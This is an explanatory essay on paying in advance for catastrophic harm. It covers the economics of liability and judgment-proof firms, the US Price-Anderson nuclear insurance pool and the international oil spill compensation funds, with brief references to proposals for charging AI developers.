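# Paying in advance for catastrophic harm through risk charges and pooled funds

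## Why lawsuits after the event fail for the largest harms

An ex ante charge is a payment, or a binding promise to pay, that a party must make before any harm happens because of the risk it creates. Governments and industries use such charges for activities that could cause enormous accidents, such as nuclear power and oil shipping, and legal scholars have proposed them for companies that develop advanced AI. The ordinary alternative is liability, in which the victim of an accident sues, a court decides who caused the harm and how much it cost, and that party pays damages. Liability mostly works for accidents like a car crash or a burst water heater, and the case for charging in advance rests on the accidents where it fails.

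### The two jobs of liability

Liability compensates people who have suffered harm and gives those who might cause harm a reason to take care. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School developed much of the economic theory of both. His survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) describes compensation as a kind of implicit insurance for victims, and begins its account of care with two legal rules. Under strict liability, a party pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if its care fell short of a standard that the court sets. Negligence is the more common rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

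Under strict liability, a firm that pays for its own precautions and all the harm it causes will choose the level of care that is best for society. If the firm spends x on care, and an accident then has probability p(x) and causes harm h, the expected loss is p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. That sum is also the firm's own expected cost, so the firm minimizes it out of self-interest. It also has no reason to take up the activity unless the gains exceed that cost. Negligence leads to the right level of care but too much of the activity, because a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway.

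Under strict liability, a court has to measure the harm and order the firm to pay for it, but does not need to know which precautions were available or what they cost. This assumes that the firm can pay, that the court can identify who is responsible, and that there is still a functioning court after the event.

### A firm that cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof when it could not pay in full the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 as one that makes him liable for $30,000, since he loses everything either way. An electric utility with $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on running it safely. Judgment-proof parties also have less reason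 to insure. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would go toward losses he would never have borne.

The gap between the total expected loss and the firm's own expected loss widens with the size of the harm. Suppose a firm with $2 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The total expected loss is $200 million a year, but the firm can lose only its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year, one percent of the total. A precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would be worth $100 million a year to society but only $1 million to the firm, so the firm would decline it.

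Under strict liability, this firm would need $20 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Under negligence, $10 billion would be enough if the court's standard included the precaution, because taking it would free the firm from liability instead of only making liability less likely. With $2 billion, the firm would have no financial reason to take the precaution under either rule. Shavell proves more generally that negligence can motivate firms to take precautions at lower asset levels than strict liability can.

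A liability cap, which is a legal limit on what a party or an industry must pay for one incident, limits what a rich firm can lose, as a lack of assets does for a poor one. With a cap of $2 billion, a company with $500 billion in assets can do the arithmetic above and get the same answer. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the American cap on nuclear liability does not limit the actual risk of harm.

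How much of this applies to large companies is debatable. Firms have slightly more reason to take care than the model implies, because a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway. This lowers the effective cost of precautions by about 0.1% if the chance of bankruptcy is 1 in 1,000. Cristian Trout, who works on insurance for AI, raises a weightier objection in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). He argues that the model counts only the money a firm has now and leaves out future profits and whatever else its managers would hate to lose. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident.

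Trout may well be right that balance sheets are not what mainly drives them. But for harms of this size, even the added threat of losing future profits does not make the precaution worthwhile for the firm. If the firm above also stood to lose $10 billion in profits, the precaution would be worth $6 million to it, still less than it costs. Trout also accepts that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect.

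### A cause that many firms share

Even a firm that can pay escapes liability if nobody can show that it caused the harm. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only when the chance that it caused the loss exceeds 50 percent. Suppose one of five firms released the chemical that made a town ill, and each has a 20 percent chance of being the source. The victims collect nothing, even if all five firms are solvent. As Shavell observes, a firm that foresees this has no motive to reduce the risk.

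Some courts have instead made each defendant pay in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the harm, often using market share as a proxy. In principle, this fully restores the incentive. Suppose a firm adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an illness that other causes would produce 3 times in 1,000. Victims then sue in 4 years out of 1,000, and the firm pays a quarter of the damages each time, so its expected bill equals the expected loss it created. But the court can calculate that fraction only if it knows how much risk the firm added, and market share is a poor guide because a company with a safer product would pay as much as a rival of the same size with a dangerous one.

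Strict liability has even more trouble with harm that several firms cause together. If they split the damages, each pays only part of the loss that its own carelessness can cause. Suppose twenty solvent firms would share a $200 billion bill equally, and one of them could halve the joint risk, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, by spending $10 million. Its expected damages would fall by only $5 million, so it would lose money on the precaution, even though total expected damages would fall by $100 million.

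Other contributions to a catastrophe are too remote to sue over. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strong liability for AI companies, gives an example in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute. A leading developer publishes details of its model, slower rivals catch up, and the leaders respond by rushing and taking less care. Weil thinks it is neither feasible nor appropriate to hold the first company liable for any harm that results.

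Remedies for untraceable harm can make it more likely that the injurer cannot pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize earlier writers for failing to distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who are never caught. If courts catch a culprit only one time in five, the standard remedy is to award five times the harm, but a firm that could barely pay for the harm once cannot pay five times that amount. Channelling, which places all legal liability for a type of accident on one party such as the plant operator, has a similar drawback. Victims do not need to search for a culprit, but only that party's assets are available to cover the whole loss.

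### No court and no claimant

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil observed that people who destroyed the world would die too, which gives them some reason for caution, but far less than the deaths of eight billion people would warrant. He wants the law to supply the rest. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that it would be too late to sue a company that had destroyed the world, and Weil agreed. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* holds that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

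Lawsuits can fail even when a catastrophe falls short of extinction. Joint and several liability allows a victim to collect the whole sum from any one of several culprits, but Weil notes that this does little good if the legal system has stopped working. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem and adds that governments are also judgment-proof in the face of an existential disaster, so they can't cover the damages either.

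Liability both compensates victims and gives firms an incentive to take care, but only compensation requires survivors. Someone has to be alive to receive the money, and there has to be something left to buy with it. The incentive acts before the accident, when a manager is deciding whether to spend $10 million on a precaution, and it depends on what the firm pays and hardly at all on who receives it. Shavell remarks that injurers would still choose the right precautions if they paid the state for the harm they caused and victims bore their own losses. So if the firm in the example is charged its full expected loss of $200 million a year, and the charge drops to $100 million if it adopts the precaution, it will adopt it. This remains true if the $200 billion stands for a disaster that would leave nobody to compensate.

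Charging in advance requires more information than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a court can wait and measure a harm that has already happened, whereas an advance charge requires someone to estimate both the harm and its probability. Shavell says that actual harm is often easier to establish than expected harm, and for a catastrophe without precedent, a probability such as 1 in 1,000 would be somebody's judgment. Waiting for better evidence would do little to solve this. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, CSER's summary of his lecture on existential risk, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener gives the inability to learn from experience as the best reason for acting in advance.

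### When the money is committed and when it moves

The possible remedies differ in when a party becomes obliged to pay and when it pays.

| Timing | Firm cannot pay | Many firms share the cause | No court or claimant survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in advance (taxes on risk, contributions to a fund) | Encourages care; compensates as far as the fund has grown | Encourages care if the charge follows each firm's risk; compensates without proof of who did it | Encourages care only |
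| Promised in advance, paid later (pledges by members of an industry) | Compensates while the other members stay solvent | Compensates without proof of who did it; weak effect on care | No help |
| Raised afterward (government relief, levies on surviving firms) | Compensates if others have the money | Compensates without proof of who did it; little effect on care | No help |

Judgment-proof firms can be made to pay in advance because an expected loss is much smaller than the loss itself. In Shavell's illustration, a firm with $100,000 runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 million of harm. It could not pay the $1 million, but it can pay the expected loss of $10,000. The firm with $2 billion could likewise pay $200 million a year if its business earned that much. If the business earned less, its expected harm would exceed its earnings.

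A regulator who knew of the $10 million precaution could order it through a safety rule, but the remaining risk would still amount to $100 million a year. The firm would bear only $1 million of that, so it would have reason to carry on and even expand. Requiring firms to hold enough assets to cover the worst case is too strict, because it shuts out firms whose activity is worth far more than its expected loss. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that the best asset requirement is therefore always below the full harm.

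One firm's charge is too small to fund compensation, however, because collecting $200 billion at $200 million a year would take a thousand years. This is the reason for a pool, which is money or binding commitments from several parties, used to pay for harm that any of them causes. A hundred such firms with independent risks would contribute $20 billion a year and have one accident a decade on average, so contributions would cover the harm in the long run. But if an accident came at the end of the third year, the fund would hold only $60 billion of the $200 billion needed.

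Governments often cover such a shortfall afterward. A stated or implied promise to do so is called a backstop. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly refuse to provide one, because they will not leave the victims of a major disaster without relief. A backstop helps victims, but firms that count on it have less reason to prevent accidents that someone else will pay for, a problem known as moral hazard.

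Insurance carries the same danger. The incentive is sound if the premium falls when the firm adopts the precaution. But if the insurer cannot observe precautions and charges the same either way, a fully insured firm gains nothing from the $10 million precaution. With its own assets at stake, it would have gained $1 million.

In another kind of pool, each member pledges a sum, called a retrospective premium, that it owes only if some member has a large accident. American nuclear operators have such an arrangement. Members can keep the money in their businesses until it is needed, and after an accident the pledges may raise far more than a young fund would hold. But members may be able to pay little if the accident has ruined the whole industry, and they will never pay if it has left no one to collect.

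## How US nuclear operators insure one another

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance and to share the cost of a large accident at any operator's plant. In return, it caps their liability. No accident has yet been large enough to require operators to cover one another's costs.

### From a federal guarantee to mutual pledges

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but insurers could offer only $60 million of cover for an accident. Utilities and equipment makers told Congress that they would stay out unless it limited their liability, which it did in the 1957 Act. The operator's insurers would pay the first $60 million of damages, and the federal government would pay the next $500 million under an indemnity, a promise to pay damages that someone else owes. Victims could claim nothing beyond that $560 million.

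Over the next 25 years the operators took over the government's share. A draft report to Congress attached to Hanson's *Response Sheet* (2021), a vote by the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the steps. In 1965 Congress decided that each extra dollar of private insurance would reduce the federal indemnity by a dollar, so victims gained nothing when insurers offered more. In 1975 it added the retrospective premium. If damages exceeded the private insurance, operators would owe an equal share of the excess for each large reactor, up to $5 million per reactor. By 1978, when the Supreme Court reviewed the Act, insurers would have paid $140 million toward an accident costing $560 million, the operators of the 63 plants then running would have paid $315 million, and the government would have paid $105 million. When the 80th large reactor received its license in November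 1982, $400 million in pledges and $160 million in insurance covered the full $560 million, which effectively ended the federal indemnity for large reactors.

Inflation cut the value of the $560 million promise by about 70 percent before the operators took it over. In 2019 dollars, it was worth about $5 billion in 1957 but only $1.48 billion in 1982. Congress corrected this in 1988 by raising the pledge to $63 million per reactor and tying it to inflation. The total rose above $7 billion.

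The government's authority to bring new reactors into the scheme expires periodically, but reactors already in it keep their cover for as long as they run. In 2021 the NRC recommended extending the authority by only 10 years, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactor, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress instead extended it by 40 years in 2024, when Public Law 118-47 moved the expiry date to December 31, 2065. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* notes that Congress did this by changing a single number.

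### One payer and few defenses

The Act places the obligation to pay on the operator. The operator's insurance and the pool also cover anyone else who is legally liable, such as the reactor's designer or the maker of a valve. After a reactor partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, this arrangement protected every company that had owned, designed, equipped or maintained the plant.

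Because the pool backs the operator, victims are not limited to one company's assets, as they otherwise would be under channelling. But a supplier whose faulty part causes a disaster pays victims nothing itself, so its incentives to be careful must come from contracts, regulation and reputation.

Japan has agreed to help finance $40 billion of small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but its lenders fear that they could be liable for a meltdown despite this protection, according to a Financial Times story excerpted in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had told the lenders that they would not be liable, but had not put that assurance in legal terms.

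The Act also takes away most of an operator's defenses after a severe release of radiation. In an ordinary lawsuit, a utility could argue that it had been careful, that the victim was partly to blame, or that the claim came too late. Since 1966 the NRC has been able to declare a severe accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which requires operators to give up those arguments. Claimants then need to show only that they suffered harm, what it cost, and that the radiation caused it. They can sue up to three years after learning of the injury and its cause, even if they learn of them decades after the accident.

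The waiver results in strict liability. Almost all states have since adopted strict liability for nuclear accidents, so the waiver matters less than it once did. Claimants must still prove causation, which may be the hardest part for someone who develops cancer 20 years after an accident.

### What the pool would pay

Each US nuclear site must carry the largest amount of liability insurance that private insurers will sell, currently $500 million, and the average site paid about $1.5 million for it in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's most recent figures (*Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, July 2025). Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so people living near a plant depend on this insurance and on the operators' pool behind it.

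The pool has 95 members. These are the 94 operating reactors and Unit 1 at San Onofre in California, which no longer runs but still takes part. Each owes up to about $158 million for one accident, plus a surcharge of up to 5 percent if that is not enough, for a maximum of $165.9 million. The most that insurers and operators together would pay is therefore

$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion.

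Operators don't have to pay more than $24.7 million of the premium for each reactor in any one year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The whole industry would therefore contribute at most about $2.3 billion a year.

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million. The remaining $9.5 billion, split among 95 reactors, comes to $100 million each. Paying that at the yearly limit takes four years, with about $1 million left for the fifth. Victims might not have to wait that long, because the Act, as printed in *Senate Report 109-99* (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, 2005), directs the NRC to ask Congress for an advance, or to borrow from the Treasury if Congress has approved it, and to repay the money with interest as the premiums come in.

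An accident that does $100 billion of damage would exhaust the pool. The insurers would pay $500 million and the operators would pay $165.9 million per reactor over six or seven years, leaving $83.7 billion of damage uncovered. If nobody added to the pool, victims would collect about 16 percent of their losses. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, payments must stop at 15 percent of the cap, or about $2.4 billion, until the court approves a plan for dividing the money. The plan must reserve some money for illnesses that have not appeared yet.

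Congress has promised to consider what else to do in such a case, but the Act does not say where the money would come from. The draft report that Hanson approved includes operators' own estimates of the worst accident at their plants, which range from $6 billion to $57 billion in economic costs outside the site. The pool would cover the lower figure and less than a third of the higher one. (The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan cost more than $200 billion.)

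Even the $16.3 billion figure somewhat overstates the fund's value. Earth Track, which criticizes the cap as a subsidy, objects to counting money that will arrive over about six years as if it were available at once. If an operator pays a $158 million pledge at the yearly limit, starting a year after the accident, the pledge is worth about $132 million on the day of the accident, assuming 5 percent interest. If the government advances the money, the interest comes out of the same capped pledges, which leaves less for victims in any accident that uses up the pool.

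The operators also have to be solvent. The draft report estimated that the companies it examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor per year, and that above this range small companies and owners of several reactors might be unable to pay. The current limit of $24.7 million is near the bottom of the range. The NRC can let an owner of several reactors postpone part of a payment, with interest. If an operator defaults, the NRC can guarantee the payment and recover the money through a claim on the plant and its revenue. It can also make automatic loss of the license a term of the guarantee.

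### The claims so far

The Three Mile Island accident produced the largest claims in the Act's history. Insurers had $140 million available, and their adjusters were ready to pay people by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. The adjusters handed out money for living expenses and asked families to return what they did not use. Families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action over economic losses, and the last of the lawsuits ended in 2003.

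The total was about $71 million, including $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. This was roughly half of the insurance available, so the other operators owed nothing. From 1957 to 2018, American Nuclear Insurers, the group of companies that writes this insurance, received claims for 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses.

This record is good evidence that the first layer works, since insurers paid quickly in 1979 and had money left over. It provides little evidence about the second layer. Nobody has seen whether the owners of 95 reactors would pay promptly for another company's disaster, perhaps while their own plants were under orders to shut down for inspection.

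### Who gains from a safer reactor

Owners owe the same retrospective premium for each reactor, including the one that had the accident. In the $10 billion example, the owner of that reactor pays $100 million for it, as does the owner of a well-run reactor across the country.

This leaves an operator with little financial reason to protect the public. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a $10 billion accident, and one operator can halve the chance at its own reactor. The expected damage falls by $500,000 a year, and the saving divides as follows.

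| Who saves | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| The operator, on its own retrospective premium | $5,000 |
| The insurers of its site | $25,000 |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $470,000 |

The operator receives 1 percent of the benefit, plus any discount its insurers offer. This happens to be the same fraction as for the judgment-proof firm that has $2 billion and might cause $200 billion of harm. The pool lets victims collect far more than one company could pay, but it does not fix the operator's weak incentive to take precautions. Large owners have a stronger incentive. A company with 20 of the 95 reactors would save $100,000 a year from the same precaution, because it pays 20 premiums after any accident.

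The cap also affects what operators do during an accident. Heyes and Liston-Heyes point out in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) that once damage exceeds the cap, liability gives operators no reason to stop the accident from getting worse.

The same arrangement gives each operator a large financial stake in how safely the others operate. If every reactor carries the 1-in-10,000 risk, a single reactor's expected bill is $950,000 a year, and $940,000 of that comes from accidents at other reactors. The owner cannot reduce that $940,000 by running its own reactor more carefully.

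An operator could try to make the others more careful, but again it would receive only a small share of the benefit. If it persuaded a neighbor to take the precaution above, it would save only $5,000 a year. All 95 reactors together would save $475,000, so it makes sense for the owners to pay for inspections jointly, and they do have an institute that inspects its members' plants. The Act itself gives them little leverage over one another, because shares are equal by law and members cannot raise a careless operator's premium or expel it from the pool.

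Operators have other reasons to avoid accidents, most obviously that they would lose the plant. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times as much as the claims. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged reactor, but the operator would still lose a valuable source of income.

For an accident like Three Mile Island, in which most of the damage stays on the site, these losses probably give operators enough reason to be careful. They are much less adequate for a $100 billion accident, because the company loses the same plant whether the damage off the site is $100 million or $100 billion.

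### The Supreme Court on the cap and safety

In 1973, two organizations and 40 people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina sued to have the cap declared unconstitutional. They won at first. Judge McMillan held that the $560 million limit bore no rational relation to the damage an accident could do and placed the cost of a national benefit on the people who happened to live downwind (*Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1977).

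McMillan also thought that the cap "tends to encourage irresponsibility" about safety. He accepted that Duke had a reason to build carefully, because a meltdown would devastate even a large utility's finances. But he reasoned that a low limit on what a company owes the public must tend to make it do less to protect them.

As an alternative, McMillan suggested a pool that all nuclear companies would pay into, in advance or through assessments on each unit after an accident. Congress had created such assessments two years earlier, but it had kept the $560 million limit, so the operators' money replaced the government's without increasing what victims could collect.

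In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed the ruling. Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the liability cap as ordinary economic regulation, which the Constitution allows unless Congress has acted arbitrarily or irrationally. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and the companies had said they would not build them without a cap. Burger acknowledged that any particular figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but he reasoned that an accident causing damage above the cap was extremely unlikely and that Congress had promised to take whatever action was necessary if one occurred.

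Burger gave two reasons for rejecting McMillan's view on safety. First, the cap did not weaken the detailed review that every plant had to pass to get a license. Second, the utility itself would suffer "perhaps the largest damages" in an accident, and the risk of financial loss and possible bankruptcy was "no small incentive" to be careful.

Neither reason really answers McMillan. The first relies on regulators to make operators take the care that liability does not, which may work but depends on how good the regulators are. The second shows that operators have some incentive to be careful, which McMillan had already granted. He had asked whether they would have more without the cap, and a utility worth several times $560 million clearly would. The Court only had to decide whether Congress had acted rationally, so its decision is weak evidence about whether the cap makes plants less safe.

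In a 2002 article for the policy magazine Regulation, the economist Anthony Heyes found little or no hard evidence on whether the liability cap had made operators less careful, though he thought the logic for expecting this was clear. He agreed that an accident would cost the operator an enormous amount even with the cap, but far less than the $100 billion of damage it might do. Because operators have so little liability for major accidents, he wrote, the NRC has to stop them from cutting corners, and he was skeptical of relying so heavily on regulators.

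### Small reactors and the unit count

The pool sets the same maximum premium for every reactor with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts, regardless of its size, design, safety record or distance from a city. This worked tolerably well when most reactors were large and similar in design, but it suits small modular reactors badly. A company might build six of them on one site instead of a single large unit, and if each counted separately, the plant would owe six premiums.

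Congress dealt with this in 2005 by letting several reactors on one site count as one if each has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and the plant totals no more than 1,300 megawatts. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not belong to the pool. The Congressional Research Service works through two cases, a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors and one with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors. The table compares them with two single reactors.

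| Plant | Total capacity | Most it could owe for one accident elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One 1,200-megawatt reactor | 1,200 megawatts | $165.9 million |
| Six 120-megawatt reactors | 720 megawatts | $165.9 million |
| One 300-megawatt reactor | 300 megawatts | $165.9 million |
| Six 77-megawatt reactors | 462 megawatts | Nothing |

Without the 2005 rule, the plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe almost $1 billion.

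These charges do not seem to track risk. The operator of the single 300-megawatt reactor owes four times as much per megawatt as the operator of the 1,200-megawatt one, while the operator of the NuScale plant, which is larger than the 300-megawatt reactor, owes nothing. Charging by the reactor would be reasonable if all reactors were equally likely to have an accident and the accidents were equally bad, and charging by the megawatt would be reasonable if damage depended mainly on the amount of radioactive material. The risk from a plant with six small reactors is probably somewhere between what these two methods imply. It has more reactors that could fail, but each contains less material, and a single earthquake or flood might damage all six, which in NuScale's plant would sit in one pool of water.

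The old federal guarantee still applies to reactors below 100 megawatts. A NuScale plant would need no more than $74 million of private insurance, the liability cap would be the original $560 million, and the government would pay the difference of at least $486 million. The insurance required for these small reactors varies with their capacity and the number of people living nearby. Oddly, large reactors all carry the same amount regardless of who is at risk, even though they could do the most harm.

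The number of operating reactors in the United States fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020, and each reactor that closes reduces the amount the pool can raise by up to $165.9 million. Reactor size also affects this amount. If companies replaced large reactors with units below 100 megawatts, the country could generate as much nuclear power as before while the pool shrank.

Ron Rispoli, an insurance broker, notes that regulators wrote the existing insurance requirements for large, conventional reactors. In *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* (2026), he expects that regulators and insurers may look more closely at the actual risks of small or unusual designs when setting the amounts of cover. The NRC has studied higher cover for reactors below 100 megawatts.

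### What the cap is worth to operators

Without the cap, operators would have to insure against larger accidents or bear the risk themselves. The money they save is a subsidy even in years without an accident, just as government-paid car insurance would be a subsidy even in years when the driver didn't crash. Estimates of its size differ enormously.

The best-known method for estimating the subsidy from the liability cap comes from Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. They assumed that the probability of a reactor accident of each size followed a log-logistic curve. They fitted the curve to the premium that operators paid for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, then used it to calculate the expected damage above the cap. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per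 year under the $560 million cap and $22 million under the $7 billion cap of 1988.

Eight years later, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a comment on the earlier article, showed that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contract. Let q be the damage from an accident in millions of dollars, and f(q) the yearly probability density of an accident of that size at one reactor. The corrected conditions are

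∫₁¹⁶⁰ q f(q) dq + 160 ∫₁₆₀^∞ f(q) dq = 0.28

and

∫₁₀,₀₀₀^∞ f(q) dq = 0.0000008.

The left side of the first equation is what the insurer expects to pay. It pays for all the damage in accidents that cost less than $160 million, and $160 million in larger ones. The right side is the part of the premium that covers those payments, $280,000 a year. The second equation sets the chance of an accident costing $10 billion or more at 8 in 10 million per year.

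Dubin and Rothwell assumed that the insurance covered only accidents causing less than $160 million in total damage, which leaves out the second term of the first equation. Their curve therefore had to include more accidents to account for the same premium, so they overestimated the expected damage beyond the cap. Heyes and Liston-Heyes found that this mistake had inflated the estimated subsidy by a factor of four to ten. They put the subsidy at $13.3 million per reactor per year under the old cap and $2.3 million under the new one.

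The corrected figures are not much more reliable than the originals, because the premium contains almost no information about catastrophes. If an accident of $10 billion or more has a chance of 8 in 10 million, it accounts for only $128 of the insurer's $280,000 in expected payments. Nearly all the rest comes from much smaller accidents, so any estimate for catastrophes depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

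A cruder calculation gives a much lower figure. If every accident in the worst class cost $100 billion, the expected damage above a $7 billion cap would be $93 billion times the 8 in 10 million chance of such an accident, or about $74,000 per reactor per year. That is a small fraction of $2.3 million, so most of the corrected estimate must come from the fitted curve rather than the NRC's figure. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the same calculation would give $9.3 million. Disagreement about this one probability, which nobody can measure well, can therefore change the estimated subsidy more than a hundredfold.

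A Canadian version of the exercise has similar problems. Heyes and Liston-Heyes report that raising the assumed damage from a worst-case accident from $1 billion to $100 billion increases the subsidy from about C$0.7 million to C$164 million per reactor per year. But making a $10 billion accident ten times as likely increases the subsidy by only about a tenth, which is suspicious because expected damage from such accidents should rise in proportion to their probability. The fitting method may be partly responsible. As they describe it, they compared the two sides of each of two equations as a ratio and chose the curve that brought the product of the two ratios close to one. The product can equal one when neither ratio does, so the curve may match neither the premium nor the probability.

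Heyes himself wrote in *Regulation* that both American estimates were "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method uses the premium to infer what insurers privately know about the risk, but he doubted that anyone at an insurance company knew the true odds of a catastrophe. He did not think his own number was closer to the truth than Dubin and Rothwell's.

Official estimates vary just as widely. NIRS, a group critical of nuclear power, cites two of them. In 1975 the General Accounting Office used the insurance premiums of the time to estimate $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. A later federal estimate was $3.05 billion a year for the whole industry in 1991 dollars, or roughly $28 million for each of about 110 reactors.

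The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2005 that extending the Price-Anderson Act would have no direct effect on the federal budget, because the government would owe nothing after an accident until Congress passed another law. The estimate, which the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works printed with its report, is correct as accounting, but it leaves out the risk that victims bear and the likelihood that Congress would feel obliged to help them.

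The industry has always called the cap essential, which is puzzling if the subsidy is as small as the lower estimates suggest. Heyes took the industry's lobbying as a sign that operators believe the subsidy is large. Operators may also worry about bankruptcy, and a company might well refuse to build a plant that had a tiny chance of bankrupting it, even if the expected loss was only $74,000 a year. It would gladly pay an insurer that amount to take on the risk, and the estimates all assume that it could. But no private insurer has ever offered an American reactor more than $500 million of liability cover.

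## Oil spill funds paid for by the oil trade

Pools for oil spills have a much fuller record than the American nuclear operators' pool, which has never had to pay for a disaster. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), an intergovernmental body in London, have dealt with more than 150 incidents since 1978 and paid £823 million in compensation, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The money comes from companies that receive oil by sea, most of which had nothing to do with the spills. The United States has stayed outside this system and has its own fund, for which it taxed oil by the barrel until the end of 2025.

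### Three layers of payment for a tanker spill

The shipowner pays first. The 1992 Civil Liability Convention, which 145 countries had joined by March 2025, makes the registered owner of a tanker strictly liable for pollution from its oil. According to the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), the owner escapes liability only by proving that the damage resulted from war or a grave natural disaster, or that it was caused entirely by sabotage or badly maintained navigational aids. The convention also bars victims from suing the crew, the pilot, the charterer or a salvage company, though the owner may try to recover money from others afterward.

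A shipowner with few assets besides the ship could not pay the damages from a large spill. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil (crude and heavy fuel oil, which linger in the sea, unlike gasoline) must therefore have insurance for the owner's liability, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Thirteen mutual insurers, owned by the shipowners they cover, insure about 90 percent of the world's tanker tonnage.

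The owner's liability has a cap, which depends on the size of the ship. The treaties state it in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth about $1.33 in March 2025. For a ship of G gross tons, where G is between 5,000 and 140,000, the cap is

4,510,000 + 631 × (G − 5,000) SDR.

The cap on a tanker owner's liability for a spill ranges from about $6 million for the smallest tankers to $119 million for the largest. An owner loses the cap only by causing the damage on purpose, or recklessly while knowing that it would probably occur.

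The second layer, the 1992 Fund, raises the maximum compensation for one spill to SDR 203 million (about $270 million), including whatever the owner pays. It also pays when neither the owner nor the insurer can. Since 2005, countries that want more cover have been able to join a third layer, the Supplementary Fund, which raises the maximum to SDR 750 million (about $1 billion). Thirty-four of the 1992 Fund's 123 members have joined it, and as of the end of 2025 it had never paid a claim. Shipowners have also voluntarily agreed to repay some of what the oil companies spend, up to SDR 20 million for a spill from a small tanker and half of anything the Supplementary Fund pays.

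The second layer is most useful when there is nobody to sue. In February 2024 a barge called the *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and leaked an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer and no known flag, and investigators still do not know who owned it. By the end of 2025, the 1992 Fund had paid 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (about US$6.5 million).

### How the levy works

Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in one year has to contribute to the Fund. Governments report the tonnages, and the Fund invoices contributors directly. A general account covers running costs and the first SDR 4 million of each incident. If an incident costs more, the Fund opens a separate account and divides the amount it needs by the total tonnage of oil that contributors received in the year before the spill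 (IOPC Funds, 2025).

In June 2024, for example, a dredger struck the tanker *Marine Honour* in Singapore. The latest installment for that spill was £15 million. Contributors had received 1.44 billion tonnes of oil in 2023, so each owed just over a penny per tonne. A company that received 10 million tonnes that year owed £104,126, even if it has since left the business, while one that began importing in 2024 owed nothing. Companies therefore cannot avoid the bill by shrinking after a spill. In effect, a company commits with each tonne it receives to help pay for the next year's accidents, much as each American reactor carries a retrospective premium.

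The Fund collects money as claims come in and returns what it does not need. After the *Erika* sank off France in December 1999, the Fund levied £118 million and later returned £51.2 million. The levies due in March 2026 totalled £34.5 million, or about 2.4 pence per tonne for a company whose oil receipts had been steady. A tonne of crude costs hundreds of pounds, so the levy is far too small to affect how much oil companies ship.

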